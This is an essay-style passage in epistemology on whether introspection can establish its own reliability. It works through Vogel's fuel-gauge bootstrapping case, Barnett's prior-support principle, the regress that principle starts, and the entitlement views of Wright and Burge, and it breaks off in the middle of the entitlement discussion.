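# Introspective Bootstrapping: Can Introspection Vouch for Its Own Reliability?

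## Introspection, justification and circular tests of reliability

Introspective bootstrapping is a form of argument in epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. A person compares her beliefs about her own mental states with the states themselves, finds that they match every time, and concludes that her introspection is reliable. But she used introspection to find out what the states were. Her conclusion seems unjustified, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. Philosophers had already discussed the same puzzle for other sources of belief, especially through Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of a car's fuel gauge, and they take most of their vocabulary for the introspective version from that debate.

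### What introspection is

Introspection is the way a person ordinarily finds out what is going on in her own mind at the moment. She can tell that she has a headache, for example, without consulting a mirror or a doctor. She can also tell by introspection that she feels cold, but not whether the room is cold, because someone with a fever can feel cold in a warm room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three minimal conditions for a process to count as introspection, which nearly all philosophers of mind accept. The process must yield judgements about mental matters, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, because she could have learned of another person's anger in the same way. Remembering yesterday's headache is not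 introspection either, though noticing that one now has a vivid memory of it may be.

Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must detect a state that already existed. Many hold that it must. On this stricter view, a woman who silently tells herself that she is talking silently to herself has not introspected anything, because she made her statement true by saying it. The dispute matters for checking a report against a state, since a check needs two things to compare.

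An introspective report is a belief or judgement, reached by introspection, that one is now in a certain mental state. It need not be spoken. The woman with the headache makes one when she thinks that her head hurts, even if she tells nobody.

Some philosophers have claimed that introspective reports are infallible, meaning that, necessarily, anyone who believes by introspection that she is in a mental state is in it. Descartes allowed that a demon might deceive him about the whole external world, but he thought it certain that he at least seemed to see, hear and feel warmth. The claim covers only beliefs formed by introspection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the example of a person whose friend falsely accuses her of being angry. She takes the friend's word for it and comes to believe that she is angry. Her belief is false, but it is not a counterexample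 to infallibility because it came from testimony.

Few philosophers or psychologists now accept infallibility in general, partly because of experiments on introspective error. A more cautious version covers only pains and other sensations, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes even that as controversial. In one of the best-known objections, Paul Churchland imagined interrogators who press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times and then, without telling him, use an ice cube. Churchland argued that the spy expects pain so strongly that, for an instant, he will wrongly believe he is in pain. A defender of infallibility can answer that the expectation may also produce a flash of real pain. That is possible, but the defender then has to give the same answer in every such case, with little to support it apart from the theory being defended.

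Self-intimation is the converse of infallibility, which rules out false reports. It is the claim that a person cannot be in a mental state without knowing that she is. A standard objection is David Armstrong's example of a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" late at night and realises that he has been steering, braking and following the road for miles without being aware of it. Armstrong thinks the driver must have been seeing the road but did not know that he was.

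Either claim could hold without the other. A woman might be right whenever she believes she has a headache, but sometimes fail to notice a mild one while she works. Or she might notice all ten of the headaches she has in a year, but also believe on thirty other occasions that she has a headache when she has none, so that three quarters of her headache beliefs are false.

Reliability is weaker than infallibility. A source is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the conditions in which people use it. Someone whose headache reports are true 97 times in 100 has a reliable but fallible source, even if she fails to notice some headaches. As the thirty false alarms show, self-intimation alone does not make a source reliable. The conclusion of the bootstrapping argument is only that introspection is reliable, so someone who has given up on infallibility can still want that conclusion to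 be true and wonder how she could show it.

### Having good grounds

Whether she is entitled to that conclusion is a question about justification, that is, about having good grounds for a belief. Philosophers distinguish two kinds. A person has propositional justification for a claim when she has good grounds to believe it, whether or not she uses them. She has doxastic justification when she believes the claim because of those grounds. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses bootstrapping entirely in terms of propositional justification.

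A man who has read in the timetable that the last train leaves at 11.40 has propositional justification to believe that a train leaves before midnight, even if he never thinks about it. If he comes to believe it because of what he read, he also has doxastic justification. If he believes it only because a fortune-teller told him so, he still has propositional justification but lacks doxastic justification, because his belief is not based on what he read.

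Justification can also be immediate, meaning that it does not rest on justification to believe anything else. A woman seems to need nothing except her headache to be justified in believing that she has one, whereas to conclude that her neighbour has a headache, she needs other beliefs, such as that he has drawn the curtains and is asking for aspirin. William Alston observed that if someone mentions an itch on her left leg, it would be absurd to ask what reason she has for thinking so.

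Immediate justification need not be infallible. In *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, Silins holds that people can have a special kind of justification for beliefs about their own mental states that they lack for beliefs about other people's, but that they can still make justified mistakes. On a view like his, a person may be right to trust an introspective report that is false, so it is still an open question how often such reports are false and how she could find out.

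### Roxanne and Raymond

In Vogel's story, a driver called Roxanne has a car with a fuel gauge that works well, but she has never checked it and has no justification to believe that it is reliable or that it is not. She cannot see into the tank and does not remember whether she filled it recently. She believes what the gauge shows.

In Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), Roxanne sees on the first day that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She infers from these two beliefs that the gauge was correct. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and infers that the gauge was correct again. She does the same for eight more days. By her own count, the gauge has then been correct ten times out of ten, and she concludes that it is reliable.

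Each of her steps looks harmless on its own. She can see the dial, so she has justification to believe that it reads "full". If the reading gives her justification to believe that the tank is full, she can deduce that the reading is correct on this occasion. She can then generalise from many such occasions, much as people do from any long run of observations.

Vogel aimed the story at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, when a reliable process has produced it. Melchior (2014), in *A Generality Problem for Bootstrapping and Sensitivity*, quotes a numbered version of the reasoning from a later paper of Vogel's. Each line gives something Roxanne is supposed to know and the process that produced it. Her eyesight, deduction and induction are all reliable, and the gauge happens to be reliable too. A reliabilist therefore seems committed to saying that she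 knows every line, including the last. Vogel thought this was obviously wrong and blamed the theory.

Reliabilists usually add that a belief loses its justification when the believer has a defeater, meaning evidence that the belief is false or that its source is untrustworthy. Titelbaum argues that this does not help, because Roxanne has no such evidence. She only lacks evidence that her source is trustworthy, and treating that lack as a defeater would go against the spirit of reliabilism.

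The trouble also doesn't come from generalising from only ten days. Titelbaum describes a variant in which Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either reliable or "anti-reliable", meaning that its readings never match the tank. She looks at the gauge once, sees that it reads "full", and believes that the tank is full. She then deduces that the gauge was right this time and is therefore reliable. This reasoning involves no induction, but it is no more convincing than the original.

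Roxanne never checks the fuel level by any means other than the gauge. If she had also used a dipstick, a match between the two readings would have given her some evidence that the gauge is reliable. But she gets both the gauge's reading and her belief about the fuel level from the same dial, so her ten cases of "agreement" are just ten times she believed the gauge. Most writers on the case say that she made no independent check. That seems right, although Titelbaum fairly complains that they seldom explain what makes a check independent.

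Barnett compares her with a traveller called Raymond, whose reasoning takes fewer steps. Raymond is visiting an island, adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan's puzzles, where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He meets an islander and has no evidence about which kind he is. Raymond asks the man whether he is a knight, the man says yes, and Raymond believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification. Raymond has no track record to generalise from and relies only on the source's own claim to be trustworthy.

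A knight would say yes. So would a knave, since yes is the incorrect answer for him, and a fool would say yes half the time. If Raymond starts by giving each kind a probability of 1/3, a yes raises the probabilities of a knight and a knave to 2/5 each and lowers the probability of a fool to 1/5. The overall chance that the man will answer an unrelated question correctly therefore stays at 1/2. Barnett's more general result is that if a person's initial probabilities for a source's reliability are symmetrical around 50 per cent, almost nothing favourable the source could tell her about itself will raise the reliability she should expect of it.

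Roxanne and Raymond both reason in a way that Alston called epistemically circular. An argument for a source's reliability is epistemically circular when the person using it relies on that source to believe the premises. A logically circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. Roxanne's premises are about dial readings and fuel levels, and none of them states that the gauge is reliable, so her argument is circular only in how she came to believe them. Alston counted introspection among the basic sources of belief, and he held that nobody can show a basic source to be reliable without epistemic circularity at some point. He also argued that this circularity need not stop such an argument from justifying its conclusion.

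Bootstrapping, the kind of circular reasoning Roxanne uses, is inferring that a source is reliable from a record of successes compiled by trusting that source. Raymond's reasoning is also circular, but it isn't bootstrapping in this sense because he keeps no record. Usage varies, and Melchior remarks that philosophers have no clear definition of the word and apply it to Roxanne's case and to cases that resemble it closely enough.

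### The problem of easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that Roxanne's case raises a problem for many theories besides reliabilism. On these theories, a source can justify beliefs before the believer has any reason to think it reliable. If a table looks red to her, for example, she can justifiably believe that it is red without first studying her eyesight. Cohen argued that anyone who accepts this must also grant Roxanne's premises. The believer can then use the source a few times, note on each occasion that it was right, and conclude that it is reliable, without any independent check. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge, because knowledge of reliability should be harder to get than that.

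The natural remedy is to insist on what Cohen called the KR principle, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*: a source can yield knowledge for someone only if she knows that the source is reliable. This wording allows that she might learn that the source is reliable at the same time as she gains knowledge from it, so to block the easy route the principle must require her to know that the source is reliable first. But then she must know that her eyesight is reliable before she can learn anything by looking, and it is hard to explain how she could find that out without looking at something. James Van Cleve has argued that theories with such a requirement seem to lead to large-scale scepticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* reports.

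Some of this remains open. Cohen examined theories one at a time, and Titelbaum notes that this does not prove in general that he identified exactly the theories with the problem. There is also an intuition that competes with the one against Roxanne. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why, if a method of forming beliefs is legitimate, a person should not be able to use it to certify its own legitimacy.

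That question is harder to dismiss when the source is a person's own mind. Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick, but the woman with the headache has no comparable test. If she wonders whether her head really hurts, she attends to whether it hurts, and that is introspection again. Still, her belief that her head hurts looks like a far better candidate for immediate justification than a belief taken from an untested gauge.

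The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using one's faculties to prove their own truthfulness was as ridiculous as settling whether a man is honest by asking him. Barnett thinks that nobody should believe an unverified gauge or an unknown islander, but that a person may be justified in relying on her own faculties without first verifying them. If so, he thinks, she may also be able to use them to establish that they are reliable. Suppose the woman makes ten introspective reports, attends each time to the state that the report describes, and finds a match every time. Does she have any more reason than Roxanne to conclude that her source is reliable?

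## The argument from introspective reports to their own reliability

At first sight the woman with the headache (call her Marta) is better placed than Roxanne. Roxanne's beliefs about her tank come from the gauge she is trying to assess, but Marta has the headache itself as well as her report of it. If the headache itself gives her grounds to believe that she has one, she seems able to compare her report with something other than another report.

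### The five premises

Marta starts with no justification for believing either that her introspection is reliable or that it is not. Her reasoning needs five premises, which are easiest to state for a single feeling. In these premises, "cold" means feeling cold, whatever her body temperature.

1. Radiance: if Marta is cold, her being cold gives her justification to believe that she is cold.
2. Self-awareness: if Marta reports that she is cold, she has justification to believe that she has made that report.
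3. Combination: if she has both of these justifications, she may conclude that her report was true.
4. Collection: if she may conclude of each of many reports that it was true, she may conclude that they were all true.
5. Induction: if she may conclude that a long and varied run of reports were all true, she may conclude that her introspection is reliable.

In premises 3 to 5, "may conclude" means that she can gain justification for the conclusion by inferring it from what she already has justification to believe. Premises 1 and 2 also hold for other states, such as hunger or an itch.

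"Radiance" and "self-awareness" are only labels. Radiance is weaker than luminosity, the best-known related notion. Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, a person is in a position to know that it does. Smithies, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, also discusses a weaker notion of Selim Berker's, on which a condition is lustrous if, whenever it obtains, a person is in a position to believe justifiably that it does. Radiance is stronger than lustrousness in one way, because the condition itself must provide the justification. Suppose a bell rang whenever Marta was cold, and she knew that it did. Being cold would then be lustrous for her even if the feeling gave her no grounds, because she could go by the bell. Radiance is weaker in another way, because Marta can have good grounds without being able to use them.

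Silins, in *Introspection and Inference*, considers Strong Self-Intimation, the claim that if a person believes something, the fact that she believes it gives her introspective justification to believe that she believes it. This is radiance for beliefs. Unlike radiance, self-intimation in the older sense, which *Introspection, Seriously* rejects as implausible, requires people to notice their mental states. If radiance is true, Marta could be too absorbed in a book to notice that she is cold and still have grounds to believe that she is.

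Radiance is more plausible for some descriptions of a state than for others. Smithies imagines someone whose experience represents an exact shade, red-48, but who is no better than chance at judging whether the shade is red-48 or red-49. This person can justifiably believe that they are having an experience of red, but not that they are having an experience of red-48. Marta's argument does not need radiance for exact shades, so she can keep to states she finds easy to recognise.

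### Ten reports

Suppose Marta makes ten introspective reports in an hour, all of them true. She judges that she is cold, has a headache, is hungry, has an itch in her left elbow, seems to see something red, has ringing in her ears, is bored, is thinking about the rent, is annoyed with her landlord and wants some coffee.

Marta's first report is that she is cold. She is cold, so by radiance she has justification to believe that she is cold. She has reported that she is cold, so by self-awareness she has justification to believe that she made that report. By combination, she may conclude that the report was true. The same reasoning applies to her second report, about her headache, and to the rest of her reports during the hour, ending with the one about wanting coffee. By collection she may then conclude that all ten reports were true, and by induction that her introspection is reliable.

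Marta's reports have to be true, because radiance gives her justification only when she is in the state she reports, but she does not have to know beforehand that they are true. For example, the itch in her elbow gives her grounds for her fourth conclusion, and without the itch she would not have those grounds.

She needs only the five premises and the ten true reports. If the premises are true, a person can become justified in believing that her introspection is reliable by sitting in a kitchen and introspecting for an hour. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to reject at least one premise.

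### Why the premises look acceptable

Radiance is attractive because Marta seems to need only the feeling. Even Silins, who thinks that much introspective justification is fallible, allows that a pain may sometimes justify a person in believing that she is in pain. If the feeling were not enough, it is hard to say what else Marta would need. Requiring a justified belief that her introspection is reliable seems too demanding, since small children can tell that they are cold without having any views about introspection. In *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, Altschul (2012) argues more generally that philosophers who deny basic knowledge (knowledge from a source that one does not yet know to be reliable) over-intellectualise epistemology.

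Self-awareness looks safe because judging that one is cold is often a conscious act. If radiance covers conscious judgements as well as feelings, it implies self-awareness for those judgements, so self-awareness need not be assumed separately. Barnett takes the corresponding claim about Roxanne and her dial to be obvious.

Roxanne reads the dial with her eyes, which she is not testing, but Marta has to introspect again to notice what she has just judged. Both sides of her comparison therefore come from introspection. Writing her reports in a notebook and reading them back would help only with premise 2, because she could read what she had reported but not whether she had been cold.

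Combination depends on little more than what it is for a report to be true. It would be odd for Marta to say that she is cold, that she has just judged that she is cold, and that she has no idea whether her judgement was true. Barnett has an argument that supports this reaction. He starts from a principle he calls Existence: given her total evidence, a person can justifiably take at least one attitude to any claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. Suppose that Marta justifiably believes one claim and can tell that it entails another. She cannot justifiably disbelieve the second claim or suspend judgement about it, because she can see that it must be true if the first is. So, by Existence, she can justifiably believe it. This is an argument for closure, the principle that in such a case she has some justification to believe the second claim.

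But combination needs transmission, which is a stronger principle than closure. According to transmission, Marta can gain her justification for the second thing by inferring it from the first. Barnett gives an example in which transmission seems to fail. A person sees a wall that looks red and believes that it is red. If it is red, then it is not a white wall under red light. But she cannot justifiably infer this from her belief that the wall is red, because a white wall under red light would have looked the same to her. She may well have justification to believe that the lighting is normal, but it must come from somewhere else. Similarly, a critic can grant that Marta has justification for her first conclusion, that her report was true, but deny that she gained it by making the comparison.

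As for collection, it would be arbitrary to let Marta conclude that her first report was true but not her sixth. But there is a general worry about joining many conclusions into one, because small risks add up. An author may have good grounds for each claim in her book but not for the claim that the book contains no mistakes. If each of Marta's conclusions has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 per cent. For a hundred conclusions it would be about 37 per cent.

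Barnett considers this worry for the fuel gauge and doesn't think it helps. The chance that a reliable gauge has made a mistake grows slowly with each reading, whereas an unreliable gauge soon becomes very unlikely to have been right every time. A run of readings can therefore be short enough for Roxanne to believe the gauge made no errors and long enough to support its reliability. Marta could also conclude only that nearly all of her reports were true, which would support reliability almost as well.

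Collection relies on memory too. By the time Marta wants her coffee, her elbow may have stopped itching, and she can only remember that it itched. *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* traces one defect in bootstrapping to a hidden assumption about how an agent's knowledge develops over time. According to the paper, the reasoning misapplies the principle of perfect recall, roughly that an agent does not lose what she has learned. If that is right, collection is a natural place to look for the mistake in Marta's argument. She could rely less on memory by reporting only states she is in at the same time, such as cold, hunger and boredom, but her list would be much shorter.

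People ordinarily learn that a source is reliable by induction from a run of successes. If each of Marta's reports had only a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of ten true reports in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Barnett similarly calculates that if Roxanne's gauge has five possible readings and gives them at random, the chance of ten correct readings in a row is about one in ten million. He compares this with a gauge that is wrong 99.99999 per cent of the time. If Roxanne believes that such a gauge was right on a single day, she can hardly go on thinking that it may be that bad. By the same reasoning, he argues, if she believes that her own gauge was right ten times out of ten, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable.

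Ten reports about hunger, itches and the like are too few and too similar to represent everything people introspect. Marta could be right about all of them and still be a poor judge of her moods or her deeper attitudes. But this is an ordinary sampling problem, which she could fix with a longer and more varied list.

### The ways out

Philosophers can reject radiance for two different reasons. One is the view that feeling cold gives Marta no grounds unless she already has justification to believe that her introspection is reliable. Barnett holds this view about gauges and testimony, but not about a person's own faculties.

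Or they may hold that a person can be in a mental state without having any grounds to believe she is in it. *Discrimination and Self-Knowledge* partly supports this view. It argues that people's introspective powers of discrimination are imperfect, so philosophers must give up all the principles they have traditionally regarded as hallmarks of core mental states, including infallibility. But infallibility concerns truth, not justification, so radiance might hold even if infallibility fails.

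According to Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, Jonathan Weisberg argues that the case against reliabilism depends on a type of reasoning that philosophers have independent grounds to reject. Douven and Kelp think that rejecting it entirely goes too far and that some fairly modest restrictions are enough.

One can also accept all five premises. Barnett notes that Van Cleve accepts reasoning like Roxanne's because he worries about scepticism. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a more limited acceptance. It rejects foolish and dogmatic bootstrapping, but holds that someone who critically uses a witness's rich body of testimony to assess that witness's reliability need not be reasoning in a vicious circle.

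| Premise denied | What the denial commits one to | Who takes this way out |
|---|---|---|
| Radiance, because grounds need prior support | Being cold gives Marta no justification to believe that she is cold until she has justification to believe that introspection is reliable, and she must get that some other way | Barnett, for gauges and testimony but not for a person's own faculties |
| Radiance, because some states give no grounds | Marta can be cold without the feeling giving her any justification to believe that she is | *Discrimination and Self-Knowledge* comes close, as does Williamson's attack on luminosity |
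| Self-awareness | Marta can make a report without having justification to believe that she made it | Seldom the main target; Barnett accepts the counterpart for Roxanne without argument |
| Combination | Marta has justification to believe that she is cold and that she reported it, but cannot use the two to gain justification to believe that the report was true; if she has no such justification from elsewhere, closure fails as well | Silins, for a related inference with a single step |
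| Collection | Marta may conclude of each report that it was true, but not that all ten were | *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, if its diagnosis applies at this step |
| Induction, or the use of premises 3 to 5 together | Either Marta cannot generalise from ten true reports out of ten, or some rule has to settle which records she may use | Weisberg, who rejects the type of reasoning; Douven and Kelp, who restrict it |
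| None | Marta can gain justification to believe that introspection is reliable by using introspection alone, and it remains to explain why this looks wrong | Van Cleve; *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, for bootstrapping that is critical |

Denying self-awareness looks like the least promising option, since Marta could write her reports down. Denying collection only because risks add up is not much better, since ten reports are too few for that to matter much. Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about whether Marta has the grounds that radiance implies she has, and what she can infer from them.

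### The state as ground and the report as ground

Roxanne's ground for believing that her tank is full is that the gauge reads "full", and she would have had the same ground if the tank had been empty and the gauge broken. If radiance is true, Marta's ground for believing that she is cold is that she is cold, so she could not have had that ground if her report had been false. This is the main difference between the two arguments, and it is why Marta's looks like a comparison of two separate things.

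Silins holds that when a person consciously judges something, her judgement gives her immediate but fallible justification to believe that she believes it. In his example, a traveller judges that his flight leaves at 1.20, then realises that he does not believe this and never did. Until he notices the slip, he has justification to think he has a belief that he lacks. In other cases, a person both judges something and believes it. If her belief is itself a source of justification, she has a ground that she could not have had if she had been wrong about believing it. Silins thinks it much more plausible in that case that she can gain justification to rule out a mistake, although he does not think this is guaranteed.

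But Marta cannot use a ground until she forms a belief based on it. To compare her report with her feeling, she has to believe that she is cold, and that belief, formed by introspection, is itself an introspective report. She can either use her original report as the belief, which means comparing the report with itself, or attend to the feeling again and form a new belief, which means comparing one introspective report with another. Either way, she has no check independent of introspection, just as Roxanne would have no independent check on her gauge if she could read her dipstick only by looking at the gauge.

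The distinction between propositional and doxastic justification helps to explain why the argument looked better than it is. Marta's propositional justification for believing that she is cold may be independent of her report. She has it because she is cold, and she would have it even if she had made no report. Her doxastic justification is not independent, because she cannot base a belief on the feeling without using the capacity she is trying to test. Similarly, *A Simple Theory of Introspection* holds that people are always in a position to know about their own mental states, but allows that they cannot always make use of that position. Radiance could therefore be true even if Marta had no independent way to check her reports.

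A defender of the argument can reply that using introspection is not the same as treating its reports as evidence. Roxanne believes that her tank is full because the gauge says so. Marta believes that she is cold because she is cold, not because she has reported it, and she never infers that her report is true from the fact that she made it. This difference may be enough to give her a justified belief that she is cold. But the argument also requires her to have two separate things to compare, and on some accounts of introspection she does not.

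*Infallible Introspection* considers one such account, which applies Tyler Burge's "containment" model of introspective judgement to feelings of cold. On this account, when Marta judges that she feels cold, the feeling is typically part of the judgement. Such a judgement cannot be false, because she could not make it without having the feeling. When she then compares her report with her feeling, she is comparing a whole with one of its parts, so the two would match even if she were bad at judging her moods, her motives or any other state that is not part of her judgement about it.

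## The view that a report needs prior support for reliability

On the containment account, Marta's comparison is worthless because her report and her feeling are not two separate things. A more drastic objection is that she has nothing to compare. If people may rely on a source only when they already have reason to think it reliable, then Marta, who starts with no such reason, isn't even justified in believing that she is cold.

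### Barnett's principle

Barnett defends a principle of this kind for testimony, including gauge readings. According to this principle, which he calls Credibility Requires Apparent Reliability, a person is justified in trusting a source only if she has prior justification to believe that the source is reliable. He uses "trusting a source" to mean, roughly, believing something because the source reported it, without other good reasons. The justification is "prior" if it doesn't depend on the source's report, even if she gets both at the same time. For example, Roxanne may learn from a mechanic in the passenger seat that her gauge works at the moment she reads it.

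Barnett argues that Roxanne can't justifiably believe that the tank is full unless she can dismiss the possibility that her gauge is unreliable and wrong today. An unreliable gauge may well be wrong about the tank today. If she has no grounds for thinking that her gauge is reliable, it is hard to see what grounds she could have for dismissing that possibility.

He then claims that bootstrapping is bad only because it breaks this principle, a claim he calls reductionist. Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes the gauge. Her later deductions and her generalisation are fine, but they start from beliefs she was not justified in holding. On this view, using a questionable source to assess itself is no worse than using it for other purposes, such as relying on the gauge to decide whether she can reach the next town. Philosophers who think Roxanne may believe the gauge must find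 a later fault in her reasoning, and Barnett thinks they can do so only by giving up principles as plausible as closure.

People can also be misled by becoming too confident in something without fully believing it, so Barnett adds a version for degrees of confidence. A source's expected reliability is the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how probable each one is for the person. If she thinks a source is equally likely to be always right or right half the time, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75 per cent. When the source reports something on which she had no leaning either way, and she has no reason to think it errs more in one direction than the other, she should be 75 per cent confident in the report.

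### Marta's record

Barnett's paper does not discuss introspection, and his principle needs adjusting to fit it, because Marta doesn't infer that she is cold from the fact that she has reported it. The adjusted principle is that feeling cold justifies her in believing that she is cold only if she has prior justification to believe that her introspection is reliable. She has no such justification, so when she makes her first report she has no justified belief about whether she is cold. The same is true of the headache, the itch and the rest. She can't conclude that any of her reports was true, so she has no record from which to generalise.

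The result is similar for degrees of confidence. Suppose Marta thinks it equally likely that her introspection is perfect and that it is no better than tossing a coin. She should then be 75 per cent confident in each of her ten reports. She should be just over 50 per cent confident that all ten are true, because that is almost certain not to happen unless her introspection is perfect. This is almost exactly her initial confidence that her introspection is perfect. To be 99 per cent confident in each report, she would have to be 98 per cent confident that her introspection is perfect, and nothing that happened during the hour would justify the change from 50 to 98.

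A defender of radiance will say that this calculation leaves out Marta's best evidence. It treats her ten reports like ten gauge readings, but according to radiance she also has the cold, the headache and the itch themselves. If those count as evidence, she can be more than 75 per cent confident that she is cold, and her confidence in her introspection may rise too. The calculation shows what follows from the principle, but it doesn't give anyone who accepts radiance a reason to adopt the principle.

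Radiance could still be partly true on this view. Feeling cold could give Marta justification whenever she already has justification to believe that introspection is reliable. But the justification she gets from feeling cold would then depend partly on that prior justification, so it would no longer be immediate.

### The regress

Marta must then find her prior support outside introspection. She could look for goose pimples, or ask a friend whether she tends to shiver when she says she is cold. But she would have to see the goose pimples and hear the friend, and if the principle applies to every source, she needs prior support for her eyes and ears as well. She could have her eyes tested, but she would have to read or hear the result.

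Crispin Wright gives a more general form of this argument in his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). If someone measures a desk and finds it 1.75 metres long, her grounds for that figure are no better than her independent grounds for thinking that she used an accurate tape properly. This isn't a problem for desks, because she can check the tape. But to test whether she is dreaming, she would need independent grounds for thinking that she didn't dream the test, and so she would already need grounds for thinking that she is awake.

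Marta's search for support must therefore go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at a source she may trust without prior support. Most people would choose the last option. But if she may trust her eyes without prior support, it is hard to see why she may not trust her introspection too, since philosophers have doubted the external world more often than their own sensations, such as headaches. Laboratory studies of introspection face the same problem, because scientists rely on perception and memory to observe and remember their results.

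Barnett mentions one way people might support the reliability of perception without relying on perception. Their experiences fit together well, and the best explanation may be that their senses are reliable. He doubts this would work for memory, because people have to remember their past memories to judge that they were coherent. Introspection seems to face the same difficulty, since Marta would have to introspect to find out how well her experiences fit together.

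Alston allowed that circular arguments can justify belief in a source's reliability, but he also thought that such a belief might lack some further desirable status that no circular argument could give it. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) calls his position "surprisingly divided". The lack of that further status would explain why Marta's conclusion seems unearned even if it is justified. This explanation doesn't help the prior-support view, though, because on that view her conclusion is not justified at all.

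### Children in pain

Altschul's charge of over-intellectualising applies to the demand for prior support. A young child who sees a red cube knows that it is there, but she may be unable to form any judgement about whether her sight is reliable. Similarly, a two-year-old with earache knows that her ear hurts.

Altschul traces the demand for prior support to an idea he finds in Wilfrid Sellars, that to know something one must be able to justify it. That may be true of a detective who names a murderer, but it fits toddlers badly, because they can know things without being able to justify them.

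A defender of the principle can point out that it requires only propositional justification, so the child needs grounds for believing that her introspection is reliable, but she doesn't have to believe it. This is reasonable, but the defender must still say what her grounds are. She has no record of past successes, and nobody has told her that introspection is reliable. If she can't yet understand the claim, it is odd to credit her with evidence for it. The reply works only if people can have a right to rely on introspection without earning it.

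### Entitlement without evidence

Philosophers call such a right an entitlement, but they disagree about what it is a right to do. Wright argues that the sceptic's regress shows, at most, that nobody can acquire evidence for certain basic assumptions. People might still have warrant for them, because he uses "warrant" for any rational right to accept a claim. He calls an assumption a cornerstone for an area of thought if nobody who lacked warrant for it could rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. He proposes that people are entitled to accept cornerstones without evidence.

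One of Wright's models is Crusoe, starving on an island where the only food is strange fruit. Crusoe has no evidence that the fruit is safe, but he will die if he doesn't eat it. Eating it can't turn out worse than not eating it, and may turn out better. Wright says a person is strategically entitled to accept a claim if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and if acting as though she justifiably believed it is likewise never the worse choice. The model comes from Hans Reichenbach, who defended induction by arguing that if nature is regular, induction is the best way to find the regularities, and if it isn't, no other method will do better.

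The same reasoning supports some uses of introspection better than others. If Marta can't tell by introspection whether she has a headache, she probably has no better way to find out. But if she is a poor judge of whether she is annoyed with her landlord, a friend who has heard her talk about him may do better. Relying on introspection would then be the worse choice, so she would have no strategic entitlement to rely on it for her moods.

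Some philosophers have doubts even about Crusoe's case. His hunger is a good reason to eat the fruit but has no bearing on whether it is poisonous. Pedersen, in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, asks whether this general kind of warrant is epistemic at all, since no epistemic reasons seem to support it. Wright accepts that being entitled to a proposition doesn't make it more likely to be true, so he treats entitlements as rights to accept or trust a proposition, not to believe it. This leads to what he calls the leaching problem, which *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues is still a live objection. If Marta merely trusts that her introspection is reliable, it is hard to see how her belief that she is cold, which depends on that trust, could be knowledge.

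For Tyler Burge, by contrast, an entitlement is a right to hold a particular belief, such as that there is an apple on the table, and a person can have it without being able to say where it comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares such rights to an inheritance, which belongs to the heir because the will names her, whether or not she knows it. In the case of perception, Burge thinks the right depends on two facts about the experience. The perceiver's or her ancestors' past dealings with the world must have helped to fix what the experience represents, and experiences of that type must be reliably accurate in the environment where this happened.

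Burge's view therefore does not support the principle that trust needs prior support. Wright thinks an experience justifies a belief only if the person already has warrant for the relevant cornerstone, but Burge thinks the experience is enough unless she has reason to doubt it. If Burge's view extends to introspection, the child with earache needs no warrant, earned or unearned, for any claim about reliability.

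It is harder to say what would count as a reason to doubt introspection. *A Philosophical Explanation of First-Person Authority* argues that nobody can cogently reason herself out of trusting an introspective judgement while making it, because her reasoning would rely on the same introspective mechanisms. But a source can supply evidence against itself. If Marta noticed that she kept judging herself both bored and fascinated by the same book, she would have some reason to distrust those judgements, even though she noticed them through introspection.

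### Altschul's use of the distinction

Altschul adopts Burge's notion of entitlement and contrasts it with justification, which he reserves for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. Justification is more demanding, because the believer must be able and willing to examine her reasons. His example is Reggie, who sees an object, notes by introspection that it looks a certain way, and infers that his experience is accurate. Altschul grants that Reggie is entitled to both premises but denies that he is justified in drawing the conclusion. A responsible thinker in Reggie's position would notice that he had relied on his eyesight to confirm that his eyesight was accurate, and so would have a reason to doubt the conclusion.

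The doubt also affects Reggie's original belief. Altschul imagines four-year-old Sally sitting beside Reggie and having the same visual experience. She simply believes what she sees and keeps her entitlement, but Reggie loses his while he is bootstrapping. Altschul accepts this and suggests that Reggie may recover his entitlement once he stops, or get a new warrant by asking Sally what she sees.

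The result is much less believable for Marta. She would stop being justified in believing that she has a headache as soon as she used that belief to check her introspection, and Sally could hardly tell her whether her head hurts. It is also unclear why she should acquire a doubt at all. If she notices that her argument is circular, she learns that it gives her no support, but she does not gain evidence that her introspection is unreliable. Altschul also assumes that Reggie's introspective premise is in order, so he never has to ask what happens when both premises come from introspection.

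### Whether a default entitlement blocks the argument

If Wright's approach works for introspection, Marta was entitled all along to trust hers, and the argument was wrong to suppose that she began with no justification either way. Being cold can then justify her in believing that she is cold, and her other states can justify the corresponding beliefs in the same way. She can collect her ten successes and conclude that her introspection is reliable, but she was entitled to accept that before she sat down, so her original right to accept it does not come from the hour in the kitchen.

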